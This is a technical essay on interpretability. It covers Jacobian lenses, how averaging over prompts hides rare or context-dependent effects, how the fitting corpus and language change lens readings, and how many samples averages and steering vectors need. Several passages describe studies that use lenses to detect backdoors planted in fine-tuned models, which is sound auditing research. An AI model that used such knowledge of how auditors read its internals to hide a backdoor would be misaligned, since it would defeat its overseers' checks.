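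The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the aim is to see the steps before an answer. But the lens is therefore a poor guide to what the model is about to output on a particular prompt.

### A rare effect can lose its place

Averaging removes context-specific effects whether or not they matter. In the toy network y = s·x, suppose the switch s depends on other tokens in the prompt, so the activation being read contains x but not s. The derivative of y with respect to x is 1 in the test prompt, but its average is 0.02 on corpus A and 0.90 on corpus B.

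Suppose a second feature, z, favours a different token and has a derivative of 0.1 in every prompt. If both features have a strength of 5 in the test prompt, each token's score is 5 times the derivative for its feature.

| Derivatives from | Score for x's token | Score for z's token | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.1 | 0.5 | z |
| Corpus B | 4.5 | 0.5 | x |
| The test prompt | 5 | 0.5 | x |

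On the test prompt, x has ten times the effect of z, but the lens fitted on corpus A ranks x below z. A lens ranks x first only when the switch is on in more than 10% of the reference prompts. The top tokens of real lenses also depend on the fitting corpus, as He and colleagues found. With only two items to rank, a reader would still see x in second place. But a real lens ranks tens of thousands of tokens, and people usually look at only the first ten or so, so they could miss a token that is ranked too low.

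Averaging over prompts shrinks both the accidental effects of a single prompt, which the researcher wants to remove, and the effects of mechanisms that operate only in unusual situations, which may be what the researcher is looking for.

Taking a median over prompts would make this worse. The median derivative of x is 0 on corpus A and 1 on corpus B, so a rare effect would vanish. Gurnee and colleagues found that medians and means gave fairly similar results, though the mean was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

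### Size, lags and contexts

Rarity is only one way for an effect to disappear. In October 2026, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions an average Jacobian favours. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian in context c from a source position to a target τ tokens later, so that J is the average of K over contexts and lags. For a direction v of length 1, they define

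- size: a = the average length of K(c, τ)·v
- lag coherence: ρ_lag = the average over contexts of the length of [the mean of K(c, τ)·v over lags], divided by a
- context coherence: ρ_context = the length of J·v, divided by the numerator of ρ_lag

Multiplying the three gives the strength of the direction in the averaged map:

length of J·v = a · ρ_lag · ρ_context

This is true by definition because the denominators cancel. The formula is useful because it separates reasons for a weak response that can't be seen in the average alone. For a single output, it gives the following results.

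| Effect of a push along v | Size | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Strength in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in every context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 in 2% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| +1 in 75% of contexts, −1 in 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 in half of contexts, −1 in the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 at alternate later tokens | 1 | 0 | set to 0 | 0 |

Context coherence measures how consistently an effect pushes the output in one direction, not how common the effect is. The toy switch on corpus A has perfect context coherence because it never pushes the output in the opposite direction. It still scores low because its average size is small. An effect of +1 in half the contexts and −1 in the rest is large in every context but averages to zero.

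In a language model, for example, a feature that represents "this statement is true" might push the model towards "yes" after "Is that right?" and away from it after "Is that wrong?". If the corpus contained equal numbers of the two questions, the average effect on "yes" could be zero even if the feature determined every answer.

*JLD* (2026), which adapts the Jacobian lens to compare images, avoids this by squaring responses before averaging. In the half-and-half example, the mean square is 1 instead of 0. Squaring also gives more weight to large, rare effects, so x scores higher than z on corpus A (0.02 versus 0.01). But a squared response has no sign, so it can show that a direction matters but not whether it makes a given token more or less likely. It therefore cannot replace J in a tool that ranks words.

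Lag coherence favours information that stays relevant from one token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of a coherent feature and the current word's type as an incoherent one. They also propose a family of lenses that multiply each Jacobian by e^(−iωτ) before averaging over the lag τ, where i is the imaginary unit. Setting ω to 0 gives the usual average. Setting it to π reverses the Jacobian's sign at every odd lag, so an effect whose sign alternates from one token to the next adds up instead of cancelling.

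The size of J can be compared only within a layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that rescaling a layer's residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights can leave the model's outputs unchanged. This also rescales that layer's J, so a larger J at one layer doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect on the output.

None of the three factors depends on how much of the model's activity lies along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example in which the only direction that survives averaging accounts for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in the activations. They see this as consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a few token directions together account for at most 10% of that variance. It is, but the theory would be equally consistent with a share of 90%.

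### Tests on trained models

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they used 512 Wikipedia articles to fit a lens from the middle layer to the last, and took the 50 directions to which J responds most strongly. They then measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes.

All three factors tended to fall from the strongest direction to the weakest, and the lens's directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. The definition guarantees only that the product of the factors falls, and only on the text used for fitting. The result shows that the ordering also holds on different text. The directions in which activations vary most were less orderly, although they often had large effects too. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the lens's directions in size after the first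 five.

This is good evidence that J picks out the directions the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about particular words, since each token's direction mixes many of these 50 with others. The new texts were also all quite ordinary.

A more controlled test used small transformers trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. Ostrow and colleagues could vary one factor at a time by changing the process, and the lens ranked the hidden states in the predicted order in almost every run. But when a state was inverted in a random half of cases, the transformers' context coherence was much higher than the zero that theory predicts for an ideal predictor. The networks had information about which cases were inverted, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context. If large models do this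 too, complete cancellation may be less common than the half-and-half example suggests.

### When the mean resembles none of its members

Suppose the Jacobian passes one direction at full strength and blocks a second in half the contexts, and does the reverse in the other half. The average Jacobian then passes both directions at half strength, although the Jacobian does this in none of the individual contexts.

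Ostrow and colleagues also found this kind of mismatch in their four language models. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians, at eight positions in each of 96 prompts drawn from 16 datasets that included code, recipes and Wikipedia in six languages. They compared the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, which measure how strongly it passes on its leading directions. In a two-dimensional plot of these values, the mean Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones. The deliberately varied prompts probably widened the gap, and the plot doesn't measure how much the gap matters for reading tokens. As with the toy switch, the mean Jacobian can still give the correct average effect.

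The mean can also depend heavily on a few of the Jacobians being averaged. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and some involved a few positions that affected, or depended on, many others.

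They then refitted the lens using only the pairs of positions with the largest effects, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 with the top 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 with only the top 1%. Discarding the weakest pairs seems to help up to a point, but the count also includes any cases where the lens shows a concept the model isn't using there. The filter also changes the reference distribution from all pairs of positions to those with large effects.

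Another mismatch is that a full Jacobian covers directions that real text may never take. Real text produces activations in only a small part of the residual stream's space, called the activation manifold, but a full Jacobian also includes changes that would push an activation off this manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of change. In the middle and later layers, the changes along the manifold cancelled substantially across contexts, and lenses built from them alone performed much worse. Errors in estimating the manifold could explain some of that loss, but the result suggests that the lens's readings depend on how the network responds to activations unlike any in the reference set, even when the prompts themselves are typical.

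### Slopes and regression lines

Yan and colleagues offer a rival account of what the average means. Instead of computing derivatives, a researcher could collect pairs of middle-layer and final-layer activations and fit the best straight line through them by least squares. Write f(h) for the average final-layer activation over the present and future positions, given a middle-layer activation h. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, says that if h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

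E[Jacobian of f at h] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope, so on this account the Jacobian lens is close to the best linear predictor of the model's future final-layer activations.

The function y = x³ shows how the lemma works and how it can fail. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative, E[3x²], and the least-squares slope, E[x⁴]/E[x²], are both 3. If x instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which produces extreme values more often, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 6.

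Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian account for this reason. Transformer activations are heavy-tailed, and a few of them are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do allow for this, and give an exact formula for the gap:

least-squares slope − average Jacobian = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) · r(h)ᵀ]

r(h) measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at h. On Qwen3-8B, they found that this gap and the error from treating a curved function as a straight line both shrink towards the final layers, which could help explain why the lens works poorly on early layers. Their measure of total error is hard to interpret, though, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which have different units.

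Even if activations were Gaussian, the average Jacobian could differ from the least-squares slope, because the derivation treats the final activation as a function of h alone, while a transformer's output also depends on other token positions. Suppose y = x + z, where x is Gaussian and z comes from another position but always equals x in the corpus. The derivative with respect to x is 1, because changing x alone leaves z unchanged, but the least-squares slope is 2, because x and z always change together in the data.

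The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes a similar distinction in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. Regression finds what tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including things that later layers compute from it. A derivative describes what would change if the model represented the concept slightly more strongly. This distinction fits the behaviour of the tuned lens, which already shows "red" where the Jacobian lens still shows "Mars". The comparison is only suggestive, since the tuned lens learns to match the next-token prediction, whereas Yan and colleagues' regression would target an average over future positions.

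Stein's lemma is therefore more useful for showing when slopes and regressions diverge than for explaining the lens. The coherence theory is easier to defend because it needs no assumption about how activations are distributed, but it does less to explain why the surviving directions should correspond to what a model is thinking about.

### Crude but useful

Nanda calls averaging Jacobians over pretraining text "a crude approach" that will find noisy directions even for concepts the lens can reach. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He still considers it useful, mainly because it takes little compute and can suggest explanations an investigator might not have thought of, though he thinks it is less suited to confirming them.

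Noise should matter more when researchers change an activation than when they read it. Suppose the lens direction for a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction the model uses, and the activation has a strength of 5 along the model's direction. Reading along the lens direction gives a score of 4, which is lower than 5 but still easy to notice. Removing the activation's component along the lens direction leaves 36% of the concept and adds an unrelated component of size 2.4. Subtracting enough to remove the concept entirely would increase the unrelated component to 3.75. An ablation might therefore fail because the lens direction was inaccurate, or succeed partly because of the unrelated change.

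Nanda and two colleagues also fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens, and ran versions of several of the original experiments. Tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, and swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the experiment could not show that the lens detected that step. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may represent in closely related ways. Nanda also suspects that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may reflect mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

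## How the fitting corpus changes what a Jacobian lens reads

Fitting Jacobian lenses to the same model on different texts produces different matrices, which may give different words for the same activation. The evidence on how much the choice of text matters seems to conflict. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no meaningful gain from changing the corpus. But He et al. found that changing the corpus's language changed the top token on every prompt at one layer.

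### Small changes to the corpus

Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting their pretraining-like corpus and, separately, masking some token positions. One mask left out the first several tokens of each sequence, where the model has little context. Another left out positions where the next token is not a letter or number, because the model is predicting punctuation or layout there. None of these changes brought a "meaningful improvement over the default".

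They scored other variants of the lens in two ways, and presumably did the same here. First, they tested whether the lens recovered known unspoken concepts, such as Mars in the question about the fourth planet. A concept counts as recovered if it appears among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and the score combines results over a range of k. Second, they removed the concept's lens direction from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

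The paper gives no figures for the corpus changes and doesn't describe how the corpus was restricted. Individual readings could also have changed even though the paper found no improvement. A new lens could rank the concept higher on half the prompts and lower on the rest, and end up with the same average. The average is enough for choosing a recipe, which was the purpose of the test, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular reading would stay the same with a different corpus.

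The published code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) attributes this to the unusual statistics of those positions.

### The same activations, read in two languages

He and colleagues ran a much stronger test of the corpus's effect. They fitted each Jacobian lens on 100 C4 texts in a single language, then applied all the lenses to the same activations, taken at the last position of each of 80 prompts. Only the fitting texts differed, so any change in the top token had to come from them. They call a lens's dependence on its fitting texts "corpus conditionality".

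One Chinese prompt stated that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the lens fitted on English text gave "London" and the lens fitted on Chinese text gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

The table shows how often the top tokens differed. The four columns are layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 of Qwen3.5-9B and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 of Ministral-3-8B.

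| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, ridge lens | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen, English Jacobian and English ridge lens | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
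| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows are a control for sampling. For Ministral, the researchers drew two separate sets of 100 texts in each language, so they could compare lenses that differed only through sampling. These lenses disagreed on 1% to 10% of prompts, compared with 64% to 100% for lenses fitted in different languages. Nearly all the disagreement across languages is therefore target dependence. Trivial flips in near-ties for first place can't explain much of this disagreement, even though the measure is strict, because lenses fitted in the same language have the same near-ties and rarely flip.

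The Qwen results lack this control because there was only one fit per language at each corpus size. However, lenses fitted on 300 texts gave much the same rates as lenses fitted on 100.

The German comparison used 90 prompts and left out words that look alike in English and German. The lenses still disagreed on up to 80% of prompts, or 87% with 300 fitting texts. Because English and German share a script, mixing two writing systems can't explain all of the disagreement.

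The fitting corpus also affects lenses that don't use Jacobians. A ridge lens, a relative of the tuned lens, learns its linear map by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge lenses fitted on English and Chinese text gave different top tokens on as many as 94% of prompts. Switching from a Jacobian lens to a ridge lens while keeping the English corpus changed the top token on 49% to 92% of prompts, about as often as switching the Jacobian lens from English to Chinese. The type of lens therefore probably deserves attention as well as the corpus.

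Disagreement is generally highest at the earliest layer tested, where the average Jacobian approximates the most computation. Disagreement must reach zero by the final layer, where every Jacobian lens becomes the ordinary logit lens, but it can rise along the way. In Qwen, disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses rises from 51% at layer 26 to 62% at layer 29.

### Two correct answers

It is tempting to ask which lens is wrong about London. Possibly neither is. Suppose x is the strength of a feature that represents the city, and the switch s is 1 in Chinese text and 0 in English text. In English text the feature raises the score of "London", and in Chinese text it raises the score of "伦敦":

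score of "London" = (1 − s)·x

score of "伦敦" = s·x

Let x = 5, and let corpora A and B be 2% and 90% Chinese.

| Slopes from | Score of "London" | Score of "伦敦" |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Corpus B | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| A Chinese prompt | 0 | 5 |

Each lens correctly gives the word that the activation would tend to produce in text like the corpus it was fitted on. On a Chinese prompt, the lens from corpus B comes closer to what the model is likely to write, while the lens from corpus A shows what the same activation would usually lead to in English.

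A bilingual corpus would not give a neutral reading either. In this toy model, the top token changes when the Chinese share passes one half, so the researcher's choice of mixture would determine that token's language.

### Different tokens, shared features

If "London" and "伦敦" were simply translations of the same reading, the disagreement would be fairly harmless. He et al. tested this with a method called Sparse Readout Prism. The method relies on two facts: a token's score depends on its row in the unembedding matrix, and the rows of related tokens share parts.

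They trained a sparse autoencoder on these rows, so that each row becomes a sum of a few reusable directions, called features:

u(w) = μ + Σᵢ zᵢ(w)·dᵢ + r(w)

Here u(w) is the row for token w, μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ(w) says how much of that feature the row contains, and r(w) is whatever the features miss. Let g be the activation after the lens has carried it to the final layer and rescaled it. The token's score is the inner product of g and u(w), so it splits in the same way:

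score(w) = g·μ + Σᵢ zᵢ(w)·(g·dᵢ) + g·r(w)

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. The features come only from the unembedding matrix, which both lenses use, so feature 7 means the same thing whichever lens produced g.

Two lenses can share most of their content but disagree on the top token. For example, suppose the row for "London" is a city feature plus an English feature, and the row for "伦敦" is the same city feature plus a Chinese feature.

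| Lens | City feature | English feature | Chinese feature | Score of "London" | Score of "伦敦" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chinese | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The top tokens differ, although the city feature supplies three-quarters of the winning score in both cases.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in the real London example. They define the dominant feature as the one with the largest absolute contribution to the top token's score, and the same feature was dominant for both "London" and "伦敦". The next table shows how often the dominant features matched across all prompts, at the same layers as before.

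| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 26% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen, English and German | 36% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, ridge lens | 11% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 45% | 76% | 76% | 69% |
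| Ministral, English and English | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 84% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

These rates include prompts on which the lenses returned the same token and so were unlikely to differ. When the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses returned different tokens, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral. So something like translation accounts for perhaps half of the disagreements. In the rest, the lenses may be reading different content.

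The corpus changes how much the features contribute, as well as which word ranks first. Between English and Chinese lenses, the cosine similarity of the full lists of contributions averaged about 0.70 in both models, while lenses fitted in the same language on Ministral reached 0.98 to 0.99. The similarity between English and Chinese lenses stayed above 0.50 after the researchers removed the dominant features. Different concepts from the same kind of task had a similarity below 0.10, so the overlap between languages does reflect the particular concept.

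Two lenses may have found the same concept even if their dominant features differ. Two features with nearly equal contributions can swap ranks, and another autoencoder might split one concept over several features. The autoencoder also has its own reference distribution. Half of its training examples are rows sampled in proportion to how often the model ranks their tokens highly on English Wikipedia passages, so it may describe Chinese tokens less well. On Ministral, a smaller dictionary of features gave a similar overlap between the languages, which is mildly reassuring.

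### How both findings can be true

If an English lens ranks "London" first and "伦敦" second, and a Chinese lens reverses them, He et al. would count a disagreement. Both lenses would still pass a test that checks whether "London" is among the top ten tokens. Gurnee et al.'s recovery score rewards a higher rank, but it takes the best result over all layers and then averages over many prompts, so it can easily miss such changes.

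The two teams also changed the corpus by very different amounts. Leaving out punctuation or the openings of texts keeps most of the corpus, while He and colleagues replaced every text with one in another language. In the toy model, raising the Chinese share from 2% to 5% lowers the score of "London" from 4.9 to 4.75 and does not change the order.

Nobody has combined the two designs. Gurnee and colleagues could have counted how often their masks changed the top token, and a lens fitted on Chinese text could be scored on their concept tests. Such a lens would probably score lower because it would output Chinese words where the tests expect English ones, even when those words expressed the right concept.

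A footnote in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) seems to support the view that the fitting corpus matters little. The paper trains its lens to match the model's final predictions, and in a preliminary test, changing the lens's training corpus made a negligible difference to how far its predictions were from the model's. The footnote concludes that the quality of a lens depends more on the model's representations than on the training text. But distance from the model's predictions is a poor test of which token a lens ranks first. If the model gives "London" and "伦敦" 50% each, a lens that gives them 60% and 40% is exactly as far off as one that gives them 40% and 60%.

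### Does the model think in English?

Fitting a lens on an English corpus can by itself make the lens return English words. This matters for the popular claim that multilingual models do their intermediate work in English. Gurnee and colleagues read English words from the middle layers of a model processing a Chinese prompt, and took them as evidence that the model was working in English. To measure how often the fitting corpus changed the apparent language, He and colleagues found the most common script among each lens's top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. A researcher using only the Chinese lens might therefore have concluded that Qwen does its intermediate work in Chinese.

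The split between scripts was less common with 300 fitting texts. It did not appear on control prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns written the same way in both languages.

The claim about English has some support from the logit lens, whose readings cannot depend on a fitting corpus because it has none. In Gurnee and colleagues' multilingual example, the logit lens also gives "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the final answer in Chinese. Ostrow and colleagues cite earlier work with such lenses in which multilingual models seemed to pass through an English-like stage.

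Even so, an English token from the logit lens shows only that the English row scored higher than its Chinese counterpart. In the small example above, the top word scores 4 and the other scores 3, but most of both scores comes from a feature that belongs to neither language. The readings are consistent with a model that works in English, but also with one that uses largely language-neutral concepts that lie slightly closer to English words. Showing that the English part matters would require an intervention, such as removing it and checking whether the answers to Chinese questions get worse.

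For many purposes the language of a reading doesn't matter, and a researcher can count a concept in every language the lens might produce. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* does this for Qwen3-8B, whose lens readings mix English and Chinese. Its list of words for falsity has 15 English terms and 35 Chinese terms taken from the model's own reasoning. With only English terms, a change in the language of the readings could have looked like a change in what the model believed. A longer list doesn't help if a different corpus pushes the concept out of the top ten in both languages.

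### A lens from another checkpoint

The average Jacobian also depends on the model that supplied the derivatives. Researchers often fit a lens to a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, and then use it on later versions. The lens then estimates what the base model would later output if it had the later version's activation. In the toy network y = s·x, if fine-tuning turns the switch on in 90% of prompts instead of 2%, a lens fitted to the base model still multiplies x by 0.02.

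Reusing a lens fitted to the base model has practical advantages. Petrowitsch and colleagues look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. They fitted their lens to the base model on 300 passages from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and used it for every fine-tuned version. This approach needs only one fit and a base model, which an auditor always has, and the lens cannot introduce signals from the suspect model. Keeping the lens fixed also makes comparisons between versions cleaner, because any change in the readings must come from the activations. However, a fixed lens cannot detect a change in how later layers use those activations.

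*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* offers a partial check by applying its base-model lens to three later checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The models were doing addition in writing, and the lens read layer 23 just before they wrote a carried digit and just before they wrote the result of a column.

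The study decoded each reading twice with the base model's lens, once using the later checkpoint's own rescaling step and unembedding matrix and once using the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the token that actually came next, where 1 is best.

| Checkpoint | Before a carry, own decoder | Before a carry, base decoder | Before a result, own decoder | Before a result, base decoder |
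|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference training | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the base decoder, the old lens still works on the new activations, at least for this purpose. Combining the old lens with a new decoder can make the reading useless, and checking only the positions before a result would not reveal the problem. It is unclear why the readings degrade so much more at the positions before a carry. For now, the sensible default is to take the lens and the decoder from the same checkpoint.

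The good ranks are weaker evidence for reuse than they look. They come from 30 carries, chosen because they mattered a lot to the model's later reasoning, and the study didn't refit the lens to the later checkpoints for comparison. Also, the target was the next token, which the base model could often have predicted too. Using the lens to read an unspoken concept that the model started to use only after further training would be a much harder test.

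### Chat, code and web text

Most people choosing a corpus care less about whether to use English or Chinese than about whether to use web pages, chat transcripts or code. No published study appears to have fitted lenses on these three kinds of text and compared their readings of the same activations. Ostrow and colleagues list their use of a single dataset as a limitation and say it is unclear what effect another would have had. Published lenses have been fitted on web text, Wikipedia articles and written-out reasoning, so the corpus is one of several possible reasons when two papers disagree.

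The differences between English chat and English web pages may well be smaller than those between languages, because the two share most of their words. The effect of code is harder to predict, because a feature for "class" might raise the score of "students" in an article about schools and of "def" in a Python file. Chat also contains instructions that change how the model should treat everything after them. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which reverses what many features should do.

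The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026, comes closest to testing the mixture of contexts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The method chooses each cluster's weight so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. Weighting each cluster by its share of the corpus would reproduce the plain average. Other positive weights are equivalent, up to an overall scale, to averaging over a different reference distribution. But the method also allows negative weights for clusters whose readings make little sense, and the result is then not an average over any distribution of text.

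Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to decode the differences in weights between backdoored models and their base. The J++-lens ranked words related to the backdoor higher than the ordinary Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 settings. This suggests that a plain average over natural text is not the best available mixture. But the J++-lens also computes its derivatives differently and was fitted on 64 passages instead of 300, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

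Anyone whose conclusion depends on a particular word can run the missing comparison on their own prompts, using the original lens, one refitted on new texts of the same kind, and one fitted on the kind of text under study. If the first two give the same reading and the third does not, the word depends on the choice of corpus. He and colleagues took about 11 hours to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts using a single Nvidia A40, a relatively modest data-centre GPU, so the check is practical for models of that size.

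## How many prompts an average needs

Adding prompts reduces sampling error but not target dependence. The number needed depends on how much the measured quantity varies between prompts and on how the researcher will use the average.

### The basic rate

Suppose a quantity has variance σ² across prompts, and a researcher averages it over n prompts drawn independently. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

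variance of the mean = σ²/n

typical error of the mean = σ/√n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many prompts. With 100 references, Merrick and Taly's confidence interval for the attribution to hour of the day in the bike-rental model was 51 units wide. At this rate, making it ten times narrower would take about 10,000 references.

Many averages run over token positions as well as prompts, and positions in the same prompt share a topic, a language and much of their context. If measurements at two positions in one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts of m tokens are worth only

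n·m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tokens. With m = 128 and ρ = 0.1, each prompt is worth about 9 independent tokens, and no prompt, however long, is worth more than 10. More texts usually help more than longer ones.

Prompts written from templates have the same problem. If half the variance lies between templates and half between prompts from the same template, averaging a thousand prompts from five templates is about as precise as averaging ten independent prompts.

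### From numbers to directions

With a steering vector, the direction usually matters most. Write the difference for pair i as dᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is the mean difference over the whole reference distribution and εᵢ is that pair's deviation from it. Let T be the total variance, meaning the average squared length of εᵢ. The mean over n pairs then has an error with a squared length of about T/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this error normally lies at right angles to μ, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

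cosine with the true direction ≈ |μ| / √(|μ|² + T/n) = 1/√(1 + r/n), where r = T/|μ|²

| Pairs | r = 3 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The ratio r is lower when the individual differences agree more. If they all have the same length and an average cosine similarity of c with one another, then r = (1 − c)/c. An average similarity of 0.25 gives r = 3, and r = 20 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.05. Matched pairs help here too by keeping T small.

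At a cosine of 0.91, a sixth of the vector's squared length is still noise. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 9r pairs, and reaching 0.99 takes about 49r.

Rare effects have a large r. If the toy switch is on in a fraction p of prompts, its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so r = (1 − p)/p. This gives an r of 49 for corpus A, where p is 0.02, and 0.11 for corpus B, where p is 0.90. With 100 prompts, the typical error in the mean is 70% of its true value for corpus A and 3% for corpus B. A sample of ten prompts from corpus A has an 82% chance of including none with the switch on. An experimental result that ten prompts are enough therefore applies to effects that are common in the corpus.

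### Heavy tails

The basic rate also assumes that the sample shows roughly how variable the quantity is. This assumption can fail when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that a few values are enormous.

Suppose a slope is 1 in 999 prompts out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the remaining one. The true mean is about 2. A sample of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the large value. If it does, the sample mean is 1 and the sample shows no variation, so the researcher would estimate the error as zero. If the sample includes the large value once, the mean is about 11. The error still shrinks as 1/√n in the long run, but getting the typical error down to 10% of the mean takes about 25,000 prompts. If the variance is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. For example, if the chance of exceeding a value x falls as x to the power −1.5, the error shrinks only as 1/∛n, and halving it takes eight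 times as many prompts.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of estimator to matter. Besides the median, they considered two outlier filters, one that drops token positions where the residual stream has an unusually large norm and another that drops prompts whose Jacobian is unusually large. Medians and means gave them similar results, so heavy tails don't seem to have been a serious problem in their work.

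In the example with the slope of 1,000, a median or a filter gives 1. That is the better answer if the large value is an artefact, such as a first token whose activations are huge whatever the text. But if the value comes from a real mechanism that operates in one prompt out of 1,000, the filter removes its effect from the average. Filters reduce sampling error by changing the quantity being estimated. Excluding a position for a reason that doesn't depend on its slope, such as being padding or the start of a text, is safer than excluding it because its slope is large. If the filtered and unfiltered averages differ, a paper should report both.

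### Steering vectors: 100 pairs or so

Braun also measured how many pairs a steering vector needs to stabilize on each of the 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these datasets.

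The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the agreement. If the reference contains N pairs and the subset n of them, the expected similarity is about

√[(1 + r/N) / (1 + r/n)]

instead of 1/√(1 + r/n). In the extreme case where the pairs have no common direction at all, this becomes √(n/N), so 150 pairs of pure noise would still have a similarity of 0.55 with the reference. When there is a clear direction, the inflation is small. A dataset that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs has an r of about 24 and a true cosine of about 0.93. Braun's conclusion therefore holds up for most datasets. But the inflation is largest for the datasets that settle most slowly, where a researcher most needs the warning.

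Braun also reports that convergence reflects how well a behaviour can be steered. The formula would predict this, since r is small when the differences agree.

The effect of steering on behaviour levels off at a similar sample size. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from up to 800 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. On held-out questions of the same kind, extra samples made little difference after about 80 to 100, and vectors from 160 samples did almost as well as vectors from all 800. The researchers also measured side effects on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the percentage change in score relative to the unsteered model.

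| Samples in the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
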